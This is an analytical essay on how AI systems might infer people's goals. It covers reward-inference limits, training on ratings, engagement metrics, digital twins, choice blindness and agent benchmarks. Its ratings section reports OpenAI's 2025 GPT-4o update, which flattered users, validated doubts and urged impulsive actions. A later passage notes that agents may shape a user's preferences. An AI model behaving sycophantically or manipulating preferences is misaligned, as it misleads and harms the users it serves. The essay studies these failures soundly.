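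People do not always act optimally, which makes their goals harder to infer from their behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, model a person as a reward function and a "planner", which covers everything that turns the reward into behaviour, including biases and mistakes. They show that even if an observer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation, any reward function can be combined with some planner to produce that behaviour. The behaviour therefore cannot rule out any goal without an assumption about the planner.

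Scientists often break ties of this kind by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any pair that explains the behaviour must contain enough information to generate it, so no pair can be much simpler than the behaviour. But some absurd pairs are barely more complex than the behaviour, which makes them about as simple as an explanation can be. In one, the person wants nothing and acts from fixed habit. In another, the person is perfectly rational and wants, at every moment, to do what they are doing. In a third, the person hates whatever they do and always does what they hate most.

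Reversing both halves of a pair also leaves the behaviour unchanged. Suppose the canteen user likes sweets and mostly pursues what they like. The reversed account says that they dislike sweets and mostly pursue what they dislike. Written as a program, it is longer by only a couple of minus signs, so simplicity cannot be used to distinguish a person's goals from their opposites. This is the general form of the problem of β = −1.

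The proof assumes a "reasonable" programming language, because somebody could rig a language to make the true pair very short. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible account of a person is more complex than the absurd ones. A sensible account would have to include the strength of each bias. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.

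People also disagree about what counts as a bias. When Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people about Allais's problem, they disagreed about which choice was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. A system that sees someone take the sure 2,400 dollars has to treat this either as a mistake or as part of what the person wants, and the choice alone doesn't show which it is.

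### What ordinary psychology adds

People infer each other's goals all the time and often agree. For example, nobody who sees a colleague take sweets every day concludes that she really wants fruit. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, and conclude that people must share assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly sensible behaviour. They hope that a few of these "normative assumptions", with enough data, will be sufficient to infer people's goals. Their result still means that designers have to supply some assumptions themselves, because a system can't learn all of them by observing people.

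Some of these methods model human psychology. Owain Evans and colleagues modelled people who plan short-sightedly or give too much weight to the present, and inferred their biases and preferences together. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) cites work in which modelling human shortcomings improves the inferred reward, but points out that all of this work assumes the way people behave doesn't change over time.

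Inferring goals from behaviour without accounting for people's psychology can attribute goals to them that they don't have. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) considers drivers with limited attention who have to avoid obstacles on a road with patches of ice. It tests whether a standard method can fit their driving by including a bonus for crossing the ice. The method could then infer that a driver who didn't notice the ice enjoys driving on it.

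The sweets example is also harder than it seems. The assumption that people usually go for what they want rules out a negative β over someone's whole life, but not for particular temptations. A smoker who has been trying to give up for years wants not to smoke and smokes anyway. To infer his goals correctly, a system needs to know that cigarettes differ from, say, library books, and it may learn this faster by asking him.

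### When the assumptions are slightly wrong

How accurate designers' assumptions must be depends on how they model a person's choices and what the system needs to learn. Skalse and Abate (2022) found that if the system must rank every course of action correctly, the Boltzmann rule tolerates a wrong value of β, as long as it is positive, but no other error. The rule tolerates more error if the system only needs to find the best course of action, because the person then only has to choose the best option more often than any other. A model that assumes perfectly optimal choices tolerates no error.

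None of the standard models tolerates an error in the discount rate, which measures how much less people value rewards that come later. Skalse and Abate (2024) proved in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that even an arbitrarily small error can make the inferred reward function very far from the true one.

Suppose someone gives next year's rewards 90% of the weight of this year's, but the system assumes 91%. The system could conclude that the person loves signing one-year contracts, which adds 910 points, and hates leaving at the end of the year, which subtracts 1,000. At 91% the two feelings cancel out, so they don't change the behaviour the system predicts, and the person's recorded behaviour can't rule them out. At the real 90%, leaving subtracts only 900 points in today's terms, so a system that later planned with the correct figure would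 sign contracts to gain 10 points. If both feelings were a million times stronger, the gain would be 10 million points, which could outweigh everything else the person cares about.

This is a worst case, and a sensible designer would exclude reward functions with very strong preferences that happen to cancel out. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the possible rewards may help, provided that the true one is not excluded. But they doubt that anyone will ever have an error-free model of human choice, and published estimates of people's discount rates vary fairly widely. Errors in the model may also go unnoticed. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that the method still yields a well-defined reward function under a wrong model of choice, but that this function need not be the person's own.

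Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, studied people who misperceive the results of their choices. Suppose a restaurant serves a good meal 80% of the time, but a diner notices only half of the good meals. The diner will act just like an unbiased diner whose restaurant serves good meals 40% of the time. Biechy and colleagues prove that an observer who sees only the choices can do no better than guess which diner made them.

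They get a more hopeful result for confirmation bias, where someone who already believes that a restaurant is good discounts bad meals. An observer can detect this bias by arranging a run of bad meals, because an unbiased diner will go elsewhere while the biased one keeps coming back. But this test can fail with the diner who overlooks good meals, since that diner notices every bad one and leaves as well. These results concern idealised learners and are supported by simulations. Even if they carry over to people, it would be hard to justify a personal agent deliberately giving its owner bad meals to find out what she likes.

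Despite these problems, the method can work well in practice. Rawat and Rust describe a system that inferred route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips, including how people trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. They report that its recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24%. They also describe a Danish study that inferred what car buyers want under the country's high tax on new cars. It used the results to predict that a lower car tax and a higher fuel tax would make most citizens better off, raise more revenue from cars and cut carbon dioxide emissions.

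The route system works as long as its reward function leads to good routes, even if the function does not capture what drivers really care about. Skalse and Abate make a similar distinction between copying an expert and finding out what a person wants, and their warnings mainly concern the second. The Danish study uses its inferred preferences to judge whether people would be better off, so those preferences need to be closer to what people really care about.

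### Training language models on ratings

Ratings look like a way round some of this, because the person is telling the system something on purpose. Companies use them to train the language models behind chatbots. In a common version of this training, raters see two responses to the same request and pick the better one. A second model, called the reward model, learns to give each response a score that predicts these picks. The usual formula is the Boltzmann rule with β set to 1, so if raters prefer one response to another 73% of the time, its score should be about 1 higher. The company then trains the chatbot to produce responses that score well. (The scores also pool raters who disagree with each other, which is a separate problem.)

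The inference still depends on why people approve of a response. A user who gives a thumbs-up to an answer that praises their business plan may have found the advice useful or enjoyed the praise. If training treats either kind of approval as evidence of usefulness, the chatbot will learn to praise business plans.

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the new version as noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Among other changes, the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI considers this signal often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But it believes that user ratings can favour agreeable answers, and that the changes together weakened the main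 reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI's checks before release did not catch the problem, and included no specific test for sycophancy. The company gave the new version to a small number of users and measured their ratings, their preferences in side-by-side comparisons and how they used it. These results looked good. Some of its expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI relied on the user results and launched. It completed the rollout on Friday 25 April, changed the model's instructions on Sunday night to limit the damage, and began a full rollback on Monday. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

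This is limited evidence against ratings, because OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment, thinks that several changes may have combined to cause the problem, and reports no test of the thumbs signal by itself. The trial is stronger evidence, because the users who tried the new version seemed to like it, yet OpenAI withdrew it within days of the full launch. But to conclude that the users' approval was misleading, OpenAI had to judge the model by something else. It used its own view of how a chatbot should behave and what it saw after the launch.

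### Engagement and regret

Many online platforms rely on behaviour that people don't intend as feedback, such as how long they stay. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) compare such a platform to a party host deciding whether to refill a bowl of crisps that a guest has nearly emptied. The guest may love crisps, or may be hoping that somebody will take the bowl away. If the bowl held salad, refilling it would probably be fine. Even a host who only wants guests to be happy can get this wrong, so Kleinberg and colleagues don't need to assume that the platform is greedy.

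In one model, each user consists of two decision-makers. "System 2" looks ahead, gets value from each item until it has had enough, and then wants to leave. "System 1" is impulsive: with probability p, an item makes it want another, and the user goes on to the next item regardless of what system 2 wants. System 2 knows this, and opens the app only if it expects the whole visit to be worthwhile.

Suppose system 2 values an average of ten items per visit, each worth 1.5, and every item takes time worth 1. Without system 1, a visit is worth 5, and longer visits mean happier users. If p is 0.5, the user watches one unwanted item on average before escaping, so the visit lasts 11 items and is worth 4. If the platform finds more gripping content and p rises to 0.8, the visit lasts 14 items but is worth only 1, although the longer visit counts as an improvement on the platform's usual measure. At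 0.9, a visit would be worth minus 4, so the user stops opening the app.

Visits can also get longer because the content has improved. If p stays at 0.5 and system 2 now wants 20 items, the visit lasts 21 items and is worth 9. The platform can't tell from the length of the visit alone which of these changes it has made. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using a small amount of other data to find out which kind of content a platform has. They also treat system 2's preferences as the user's actual preferences, which is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann describe. Many people would accept it, but someone who regrets having been too sensible all their life might not.

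Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, tested how far engagement departs from what people say they want. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American Twitter users. For each user, a browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown, and the researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Users then saw all these tweets in random order and answered questions about each, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

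Tweets from the engagement-based feed expressed more anger than those from the chronological feed, by 0.47 standard deviations (a measure of how much the tweets vary). They were also more partisan and more hostile to the other political side, by 0.24 standard deviations each, and they made readers feel worse about that side, by 0.17. Users did not prefer the political tweets the ranking selected. Earlier experiments at Twitter had found that people spend more time on the platform with the engagement-based ranking, so their behaviour alone would suggest that they like it better.

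Milli and colleagues also built a third feed from the tweets that each user said they valued most. It contained less material that was angry, partisan or hostile, but it may also have favoured tweets that agreed with the user's existing views. The researchers assembled this feed afterwards from the survey answers, in an exploratory analysis, and nobody used it, so the study can't show whether people would have stuck with it or been happier. What people say they want can also be unreliable. Someone may say in a survey that they want calmer politics because it sounds better, or may form an opinion of a tweet only when asked for one.

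### Copies of individual people

Armstrong and Mindermann's observer knows exactly what a person would do. The closest real attempts at this are "digital twins", language models that use what a person has said before to answer questions as that person would. Joon Sung Park and co-authors built digital twins of about 1,000 people from interviews. According to *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), the twins scored 0.83 on questions from the long-running American General Social Survey, and 0.86 when they also had survey answers. They scored 0.80 on a personality test and 0.66 on economic games, in which people make choices about money.

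Researchers calculate these figures by dividing the copy's accuracy by the person's agreement with their own earlier answers, so 83% is not the share of answers the copies got right. They adjust for this agreement because people don't always give the same answer when asked the same question again, and it seems unfair to expect a copy to match people's answers more closely than they do themselves. If someone repeats 80% of their answers and the copy matches 68%, the score is 0.85.

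A model given only demographic details, such as age and sex, scored 0.74 on the same survey. Adding the interview raised the score by only 0.09, to 0.83. The lower score on the games is a bigger concern for a personal agent, which has to predict choices as well as opinions.

Later tests cover more people and more kinds of question. Twin-2K-500, a dataset that Olivier Toubia and colleagues published in 2025, has over 2,000 people's answers to 500 questions for building the twins and 88 more for testing them, across 17 tasks. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) uses it to examine which earlier answers should count towards each prediction. For each of its 600 cases, it scores the predictions separately against human answers from two rounds of the survey, so a prediction can be right about a person in one round and wrong in the next.

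A digital twin can also score well without learning much about the individual. If most people score near 3 out of 5 for sociability, a model that answers 3 for everyone will usually be close, but it will be wrong about people who are very solitary or very outgoing. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) tested for this by checking personality predictions separately for people with low and high scores. Many models' predictions stayed close to the population average, even when their average error was low. GPT-4 was the most convincing exception, though only within limits.

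Dividing a twin's accuracy by the person's self-agreement can also produce scores above 1. Suppose someone answers yes to a question 80% of the time, more or less at random. Two of their answers will agree 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), but a twin that always says yes will match 80% of their answers and score about 1.18. A score of 1 therefore doesn't show that a twin has captured everything stable about a person.

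The score also treats all inconsistency alike, whether the person misread a question, changed their mind or never had a settled view. If the nurse values an hour of her time at 36 dollars in one survey and 20 in the next, researchers can excuse a twin that gets one of them wrong, but her agent still has to choose a figure before it answers the clinic.

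## Whether people know their own goals

If a nurse gives different values for an hour of her time in two surveys, the surveys may have measured her figure badly, or she may have no figure at all. A goal is opaque if the person who has it cannot fully state or identify it in advance. If many goals are opaque, a system that has trouble inferring them from behaviour can't solve the problem just by asking people.

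There are three arguments that people do not know their own goals: they may misreport why they make their choices, form a preference only when somebody asks for it, or find out what they want by acting.

### The reasons people give

The nurse will give an answer if asked why she prefers the clinic. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977), a much-cited review, argued that such answers do not come from observing one's own mind. It examined experiments in which psychologists had changed people's behaviour and also asked them how they felt.

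In one experiment, people took a series of painful electric shocks during a learning task and then agreed to do it again. Some heard that the research was very important, and others that the experimenter was little more than curious. In the second round, those given the poorer reason learned faster and had weaker skin responses, as if they had persuaded themselves that the shocks weren't so bad. But they didn't rate the shocks as significantly less painful.

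In another experiment, people with a fear of snakes looked at slides while listening to what they believed was their own heartbeat. The fake heartbeat sped up before electric shocks but stayed steady for pictures of snakes. Afterwards these people went closer to a live boa constrictor than people who knew the sounds were meaningless, yet they described themselves as no less afraid. In a third experiment, people wrote essays against their own opinions, and their opinions shifted towards what they had written. When researchers asked what they had thought a week earlier, the participants said they had already held their new opinion.

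Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their own behaviour with everyday theories about its causes. On this view, when the nurse says she likes the clinic for its short journey, she is relying on a general belief that short journeys make people like a job. She will be right if the real cause was noticeable and plausible. If she was swayed by a receptionist who reminded her of her sister, she will probably still mention the journey.

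The evidence does not fully support this conclusion. People's ratings often didn't match their behaviour, but this may be because a rating scale is less sensitive than an electrode on the skin. When Nisbett and Wilson asked the original researchers how closely ratings and behaviour were correlated, only three could still supply the data, and all three correlations were close to zero. Critics replied that the review never defined the mental processes that people supposedly can't report. They also reanalysed a later experiment by Nisbett and found clear signs that its participants had some access to those processes. They thought it more useful to ask when people have such access than whether they have it.

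The review is also mostly about causes. The nurse could know that she prefers the clinic but be wrong about why, and an agent choosing between these two jobs needs to know only which she prefers. If a third job comes up, the agent also needs to know why, just as it needed to know why she had been taking taxis once the tram line opened.

### Swapped choices

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues tested whether people even keep track of what they chose. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter handed them the chosen photograph and asked them to explain their choice. In three of the 15 rounds, he used a card trick to hand them the other photograph instead.

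Participants noticed only 46 of 354 swaps (13%) at the time, and at most 26% counting everything they mentioned in interviews afterwards. Overall, they didn't notice more swaps when the two faces looked very different than when they looked similar, but they did notice more when they had unlimited time to choose.

Participants explained choices they hadn't made with as much confidence, detail and emotion as choices they had made. Some named features that only the swapped-in face had, such as dark hair when they had picked a blonde. Others described the face they had picked, for example by praising the smile of a woman who looked solemn in the photograph in front of them.

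Hall et al. (2010), in *Magic at the Marketplace*, got similar results with jam and tea. Tasters noticed no more than a third of the swaps, and no more than half even when the experimenters swapped cinnamon-apple jam for bitter grapefruit.

*Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014) describes choice blindness as replicated across a variety of domains, but the size of the effect varies widely. In *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness*, participants detected 34% of swaps between neutral faces and 18% between sad ones. In *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, participants detected 40.5% of swaps. Detection rates also depend on when people are asked. In *Warnings to Counter Choice Blindness for Identification Decisions*, people detected 19% of swaps immediately and 61% at some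 point.

That gap could mean people notice but keep quiet. Johansson told the British Psychological Society that interviews after the original experiment had ruled this out. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues tested it more directly in *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025). They ran the experiment on a computer with colour photographs and measured participants' pupils, which widen with surprise. Afterwards they gave everyone a sheet of all the pairs and asked which had involved a swap.

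The 41 participants spoke up about 56% of the swaps. On the sheet, they correctly identified more than four-fifths of those they had let pass, with few false alarms. Their pupils also widened at swaps they didn't mention. Some thought they had pressed the wrong key, and others took the swaps to be part of the experiment. In a second experiment, which used grey photographs of faces as in the original, people later identified only 20 of the 68 swaps they had let pass. Grassi and colleagues think faces are hard to remember, but this result is more compatible with people really not noticing the swaps. Their experiments also didn't use sleight of hand, so people may keep quiet for different reasons when an experimenter hands them the wrong photograph.

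The original experiments probably exaggerate how little people know about their choices, but they still give reason to doubt a system that relies on people's explanations. In the first of the new experiments, ten people never mentioned a swap, and eight of them said afterwards that they had given reasons for choosing the picture on the screen. They knew they had picked a different picture and still gave plausible reasons for choosing this one. An agent that stored those reasons as evidence of taste would learn the wrong preferences.

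### Preferences made to order

Decision researchers have found that people express different preferences when they choose between options, rate them or put a price on them. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, cite this work and conclude that asking about a preference is part of forming it. Preferences formed while a person is being asked or is choosing are called constructed preferences.

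The classic demonstration is the preference reversal, which the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported in 1971. They used pairs of bets with roughly equal average winnings. Here is an invented pair of the same type:

- The safe bet gives a 90% chance of 10 dollars, so it is worth 9 dollars on average.
- The long shot gives a 20% chance of 45 dollars, which is also worth 9 dollars on average.

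Many people who choose a safe bet over a long shot still put a higher price on the long shot. Suppose someone prices the safe bet at 8 dollars and the long shot at 12. If these prices are what the bets are worth to him, he prefers the long shot, yet he chose the safe bet. If he acted on all his answers, a trader could sell him the long shot for 12 dollars, swap it for the safe bet, which he would choose over it, and buy the safe bet back for 8, leaving him with no bet and 4 dollars less.

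A common explanation is that people pay most attention to the chance of winning when they choose. When they set a price in dollars, they start from the prize, which is also in dollars, and don't adjust enough for the risk of getting nothing. One answer might still be the true preference and the other a mistake, but we can't tell which from the answers alone. An agent that asked the nurse what she would charge for an extra hour of work could value her time differently from one that asked her to choose between two shifts.

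In 2003 Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec published the anchoring experiment with social security numbers that Armstrong and Mindermann cite. People first considered the last digits of their number as a price, then named the most they would pay for an item such as a bottle of wine. Those with higher digits tended to offer more, but people still offered more for a better bottle than for a worse one. Ariely and his co-authors called this pattern coherent arbitrariness.

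Coherent arbitrariness would be a problem for the fixed-goal model because a consistency check wouldn't detect it. A person's prices could satisfy all of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions even if an irrelevant number had set their general level. But it is unclear how strong anchoring is. Zacharias Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List later repeated part of the study and found a weaker effect. Their result is evidence against the idea that an irrelevant number can move a valuation to almost any level, though it doesn't show that people have exact prices in mind.

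### Finding out by acting

The American philosopher John Dewey, as Kanwal and Tran summarise him, thought that goals emerge during action rather than before it. People hold them as provisional "ends-in-view" and adjust them as they see what happens. The nurse might take the clinic job to get home earlier, find that she enjoys running the vaccination sessions, and start to aim for a career in public health. Getting home earlier was a real goal that guided her decision, but it would be a poor description of what she was working towards a year later.

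Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and critic of artificial intelligence, argued for a stronger claim in the 1970s, that a person recognises a need only once something meets it. Before that, the person may feel only a restlessness with no definite object. Afterwards, they feel that they had needed this thing all along, which hides how indefinite the need was. If Dreyfus is right, people's accounts of their past goals will make those goals look more fixed than they were. The essay writers who remembered their new opinion as their old one made a similar mistake, though about opinions rather than goals.

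The organisational theorist James March wrote in *Bounded Rationality, Ambiguity, and the Engineering of Choice* (1978) that rational choice requires two guesses, one about uncertain future consequences and one about "uncertain future preferences". The nurse has to guess what working at the clinic will be like and what she will care about once she is there. March observed that research on the first guess had already produced theories of bounded rationality, which allow for people's limited knowledge and ability to calculate, while work on the second had only recently begun.

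March's point holds even if introspection is perfect, because nobody can introspect on preferences they don't have yet. An automated system with records of thousands of nurses who moved from hospitals to clinics might guess this nurse's future preferences better than she can. Harari's imagined Google would have this advantage, but a good forecast of what she will want doesn't establish that she wants it now.

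### Discovery or creation

Defenders of fixed goals can reply that the nurse wanted public-health work from the start but needed the clinic to find that out. This is convincing for simple tastes. Someone who has never eaten a durian can't say whether she will like it, but her senses may largely determine the answer before the first bite. Her uncertainty would then be a lack of data, which a system could fix by offering samples.

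The reply is hard to refute, because anyone who comes to want something must have been capable of coming to want it. But suppose six months in an operating theatre would have made the nurse just as keen on surgery. Then nothing about her at the start favoured one career over the other, and saying that she had both goals all along wouldn't help an agent choose her first placement.

Experiments could help to show whether people discover their preferences or create them. Researchers would randomly assign similar people to try the same options in different orders, then compare their preferences at the end. If people are discovering what they already wanted, the starting point should matter less as they gain experience. If they are creating preferences, the groups should continue to differ, each favouring whatever it tried first. Anchoring experiments vary the starting point in a similar way,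 so the size and duration of their effects are relevant evidence.

Even if the groups converged, the same experience might have given everybody the same new taste. But if a measurement taken before people try anything predicts what each of them will end up wanting, whatever order they try things in, they probably already had preferences to discover.

The swapping experiments provide a more direct test, since they make people believe they chose an option they had turned down. Taya and colleagues describe earlier findings that people then like the rejected option more. A pre-existing preference can't easily explain this, because people had first preferred the other option. However, the change in these studies appeared within seconds of the choice, and Grassi and colleagues point to conflicting results. They suspect that people with no strong view change their minds and later forget what they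 first chose. According to Kanwal and Tran, ordinary choices also change preferences mostly when those preferences are already weak or uncertain.

There is some evidence that preferences can be created, mainly where people had little preference to start with. People are also most likely to ask an agent for help in these cases. If the nurse has no settled preference between specialities, the first placement her agent arranges may partly determine the goal that the agent is later credited with satisfying.

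### Familiar choices

The fixed-goal model works much better for things that people choose often. A man who has bought the same coffee for ten years doesn't need to construct a preference at the shelf, and he would notice if the shop gave him a different brand. In research that Grassi and colleagues cite, children choosing between familiar brands of chocolate detected about 85% of swaps. Adults detected almost all false versions of their answers about their misconduct, such as cheating in an exam, and detected more changes on subjects they felt strongly about. In both of Grassi and colleagues' own experiments, people were more likely to report a swap when they had been confident of their choice.

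This evidence is indirect because it shows that people recognise their familiar choices, while an agent needs to know whether they would choose the same again. But it fits the findings on weak preferences, and it suggests that results from photographs of strangers may not hold for someone's weekly shopping.

Familiarity also differs from importance. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* reports that adolescents immediately detected 11% of swaps in choices highly relevant to themselves and 10% in choices of low relevance. A first marriage or a change of career matters much more than familiar choices such as groceries, but is new to the person making it. Harari's Google moves from films, which people have chosen hundreds of times, to marriage partners, whom they may choose only once.

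### Agents with vague instructions

A more ordinary problem for personal agents is that users often leave things out. *UserBench* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) is one test of this, in which AI models plan trips for a simulated user played by another AI model. The user starts with only the basic requirements and hints at further preferences bit by bit, when the agent asks about them or when the conversation has stalled for too long. For example, a user who wants a direct flight might mention having a tightly packed schedule. The agent then searches a list of flights, hotels or restaurants in which most of the options are wrong.

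The best model, GPT-4o, scored 0.33 out of a possible 1. No model uncovered more than about 26% of the preferences through its own questions. When models could submit several options and only the best one counted, GPT-4o's score rose to 0.71, although the share of preferences it uncovered, including those the user volunteered, fell from 27% to 15%. The score rose mostly because several options covered more of the user's possible preferences. Longer conversations didn't reliably help.

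That test used models from 2024 and 2025, but newer ones still have trouble. In *iPrefBench*, Ning, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 130 incomplete requests on a simulated iPhone, along with a record of 3,051 things its owner had done. An agent can work out some of the missing details from the record, such as the owner's usual restaurant, but it can learn others, such as tomorrow's party size, only by asking. Claude Opus 5, the best performer, carried out 91.6% of the required actions but got everything right in only 47.7% of tasks. It asked for 44% of the details that only the owner could supply. Some agents didn't recognise that there was anything to ask. One was told to book a round trip but wasn't given dates, and it accepted the dates the app had already filled in.

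Ning and colleagues also told agents to clear up uncertainties before starting. With this instruction, Claude Sonnet 5's success rate rose from 39% to 54%, but more than half of its questions were unnecessary. A longer record of the owner's behaviour helped agents infer habits, but only up to a point. For one model, Qwen3.8-27B, the 50 most relevant events were about as useful as the whole history. Given more history, the model also asked for fewer of the details that it could get only from the owner. This counts against the hope, expressed in both Harari's scene and Zuckerberg's letter, that a system can learn what someone wants on a particular evening by observing them enough.

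*AcCoRD* (2026), which takes some of its travel tasks from UserBench, comes closest to testing Dreyfus's claim. It includes "triggered" preferences, which the user expresses only after the agent brings up something relevant. For instance, a shopper who has never heard of carbon-fibre plates in running shoes may want them once the agent mentions a pair that has them. Asking general questions beforehand would not reveal this preference. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, satisfied every preference in at most 29% of shopping tasks and 21% of travel tasks. In shopping, the models' average scores on triggered preferences ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, compared with 0.71 to 0.84 for firm requirements that the user hadn't mentioned. The gap was smaller in travel, where several models scored no better at finding a substitute for an impossible first wish than they did on triggered preferences.

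Yet all of these tests give the user a fixed goal. AcCoRD's shopper is instructed from the start to want carbon-fibre plates, but not to reveal this until the agent mentions them. In *ToolTurns* (2026), a collection of 2,620 such problems, the hidden goal is a list of values the user already has in mind. *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents* (2025) creates vague requests by removing details from precise ones. In iPrefBench, where the phone owner's history gave weak or mixed evidence of a preference, the researchers edited the history until the preference was clear.

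These tests fix the user's goals in advance, which is reasonable because scoring requires known answers. Low scores therefore show how badly agents discover goals that already exist, but even a perfect score wouldn't show how they would treat someone whose goal is still forming. A real runner who hears about carbon-fibre plates may have needed them all along, or the agent may have just talked her into them. The agent would get full marks on AcCoRD in either case.

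## Goals that change, and systems that change them

A runner who hears about carbon-fibre plates and starts to want them in her shoes may just have learned a new way to run faster, which she wanted all along. In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, the economists Stigler and Becker (1977) argued that most apparent changes of taste can be explained this way. They compared tastes to the Rocky Mountains, which will still be there next year and are the same for everybody. If they were right, a system could learn a person's basic goals once and serve them for life.

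### The case for stable tastes

Stigler and Becker argue that people buy things like concert tickets and jewellery because they ultimately want musical enjoyment and prestige. They produce these for themselves from goods, time, skill and knowledge. On this view, people's tastes stay the same, and only the goods and time needed to satisfy them change.

Stigler and Becker's main example is music. People who listen to a lot of good music often come to want more of it. This looks like a preference shift, meaning a change over time in what a person wants, whatever its cause. Stigler and Becker reply that practice has made the listener better at enjoying music. Suppose the listener is a nurse whose time is worth 36 dollars an hour. As a beginner, she gets one unit of enjoyment from an hour of string quartets, so the unit costs her 36 dollars. Two years later, she gets three units from the same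 hour, at 12 dollars each. She now seeks out more musical enjoyment because it has become cheaper for her.

In Stigler and Becker's theory, each experience of euphoria from heroin makes the next one harder to produce. If the user's demand for euphoria barely responds to its price, he will take more and more heroin while getting less and less euphoria, even though his tastes haven't changed. They explain old people's attachment to custom similarly. Old people's skills suit the world they grew up in, and they have few years left to benefit from new ones. Advertising, in this theory, changes what people believe a product will do for them. If an advert convinces a buyer that a necklace brings twice the prestige, the price of each unit of prestige halves, whether or not the belief is true.

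Stigler and Becker accept that nobody can prove their thesis directly, and ask readers to judge it by its usefulness. It is useful to economists because an economist who attributes a change in behaviour to changed tastes may stop looking for the price or skill that caused it. It helps an automated decision system much less, because an agent that books the nurse's evenings has to know that she now likes quartets, whether she has acquired a new taste or a new skill. The thesis is also very hard to refute, since one can always attribute a change in behaviour to an unmeasured skill or belief. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues made a related complaint that utility functions can fit almost any behaviour.

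The claim that tastes are the same for everyone looks even weaker. *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (2014), an experiment that borrows Stigler and Becker's title, randomly changed the opportunities open to people and measured their attitude to risk, competitiveness and confidence. People differed considerably on these measures at any one time. Stigler and Becker could attribute these differences to skills and circumstances, but an agent still couldn't use one client's choices as a guide to another's.

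### What long-term studies find

Psychologists usually measure stability by testing the same people twice and correlating the results. A correlation of 1 means that everyone has kept their place relative to everyone else, but the whole group may still have changed, for example by becoming more cautious with age.

Personality is very stable by this measure. Replication Index's *Open SOEP no significant personality change over 12 years* (2019), a blog post about a large German household survey, reports one-year correlations above 0.9. If each year's changes accumulated, a yearly correlation of 0.9 would fall to about 0.35 after ten years (0.9 to the tenth power). But people may also move away from a lasting trait level and later return to it. The post cites a model, based on smaller studies, in which such a trait accounts for about 70% of the reliable variation in personality. The correlation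 would then never fall below about 0.7.

Attitudes to risk are harder to measure. Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, combined data from 579,114 people on 358 measures of risk preference, with some retests about 20 years apart. They separated real change from reliability, the share of the differences between people that isn't random error. Average reliability was 0.61 for questions about how willing people are to take risks, 0.60 for questions about how often they do risky things, and only 0.25 for tasks such as choosing between lotteries. At a reliability of 0.25, results from two sessions would have a correlation of only about 0.25 even if nobody's attitudes changed, so a low correlation on these tasks is poor evidence that people changed their minds.

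Reliability also varied widely around the averages. Among the questions about frequency, it was 0.91 for smoking and 0.18 for ethical risks. Different measures of risk preference agreed so little that Bagaïni and colleagues doubt whether the measures capture the same thing. If they don't, the nurse may have no general appetite for risk that an agent could learn. She might put her savings in shares and still refuse to change jobs without a signed contract.

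A life-long agent would need to know about specific wants, and the evidence on their stability is less reassuring. *Personality Stability and Change* (2022), a meta-analysis of longitudinal studies, found that narrow traits were less stable than broad ones. Stability also varies with age, though Seifert, Rohrer and colleagues (2022), in *The Development of the Rank-Order Stability of the Big Five*, describe conflicting findings on whether it rises until midlife and then declines.

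None of these measures directly assesses values, the general principles by which people judge what matters. A conscientious woman may work hard for her church for twenty years, lose her faith, and then work just as hard for a humanist charity. Her conscientiousness score would hardly change, but an agent that kept donating to the church on her behalf would be serving a goal she no longer has.

### Which self to serve

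The philosopher L. A. Paul argued in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that some experiences teach people something they could not have learned any other way and also change what they care about. Her best-known example is having a first child. A woman who has never been a parent can't fully know what parenthood will be like for her, and it may change the preferences she would use to judge it.

An agent could serve the woman as she is now, who may care most about her work and free evenings, or the mother she might become, who may say she would never go back. The mother knows more about parenthood, which is a reason to trust her judgment. But becoming a parent also gave her the attachment that shapes that judgment, and if she had stayed childless, she might have been just as glad of that. Even a good forecast of her later satisfaction wouldn't settle whether a kind of satisfaction she doesn't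 yet care about should count in her decision. Paul suggests that people can choose such experiences to discover who they will become, but this is little help to someone who has no interest in finding out.

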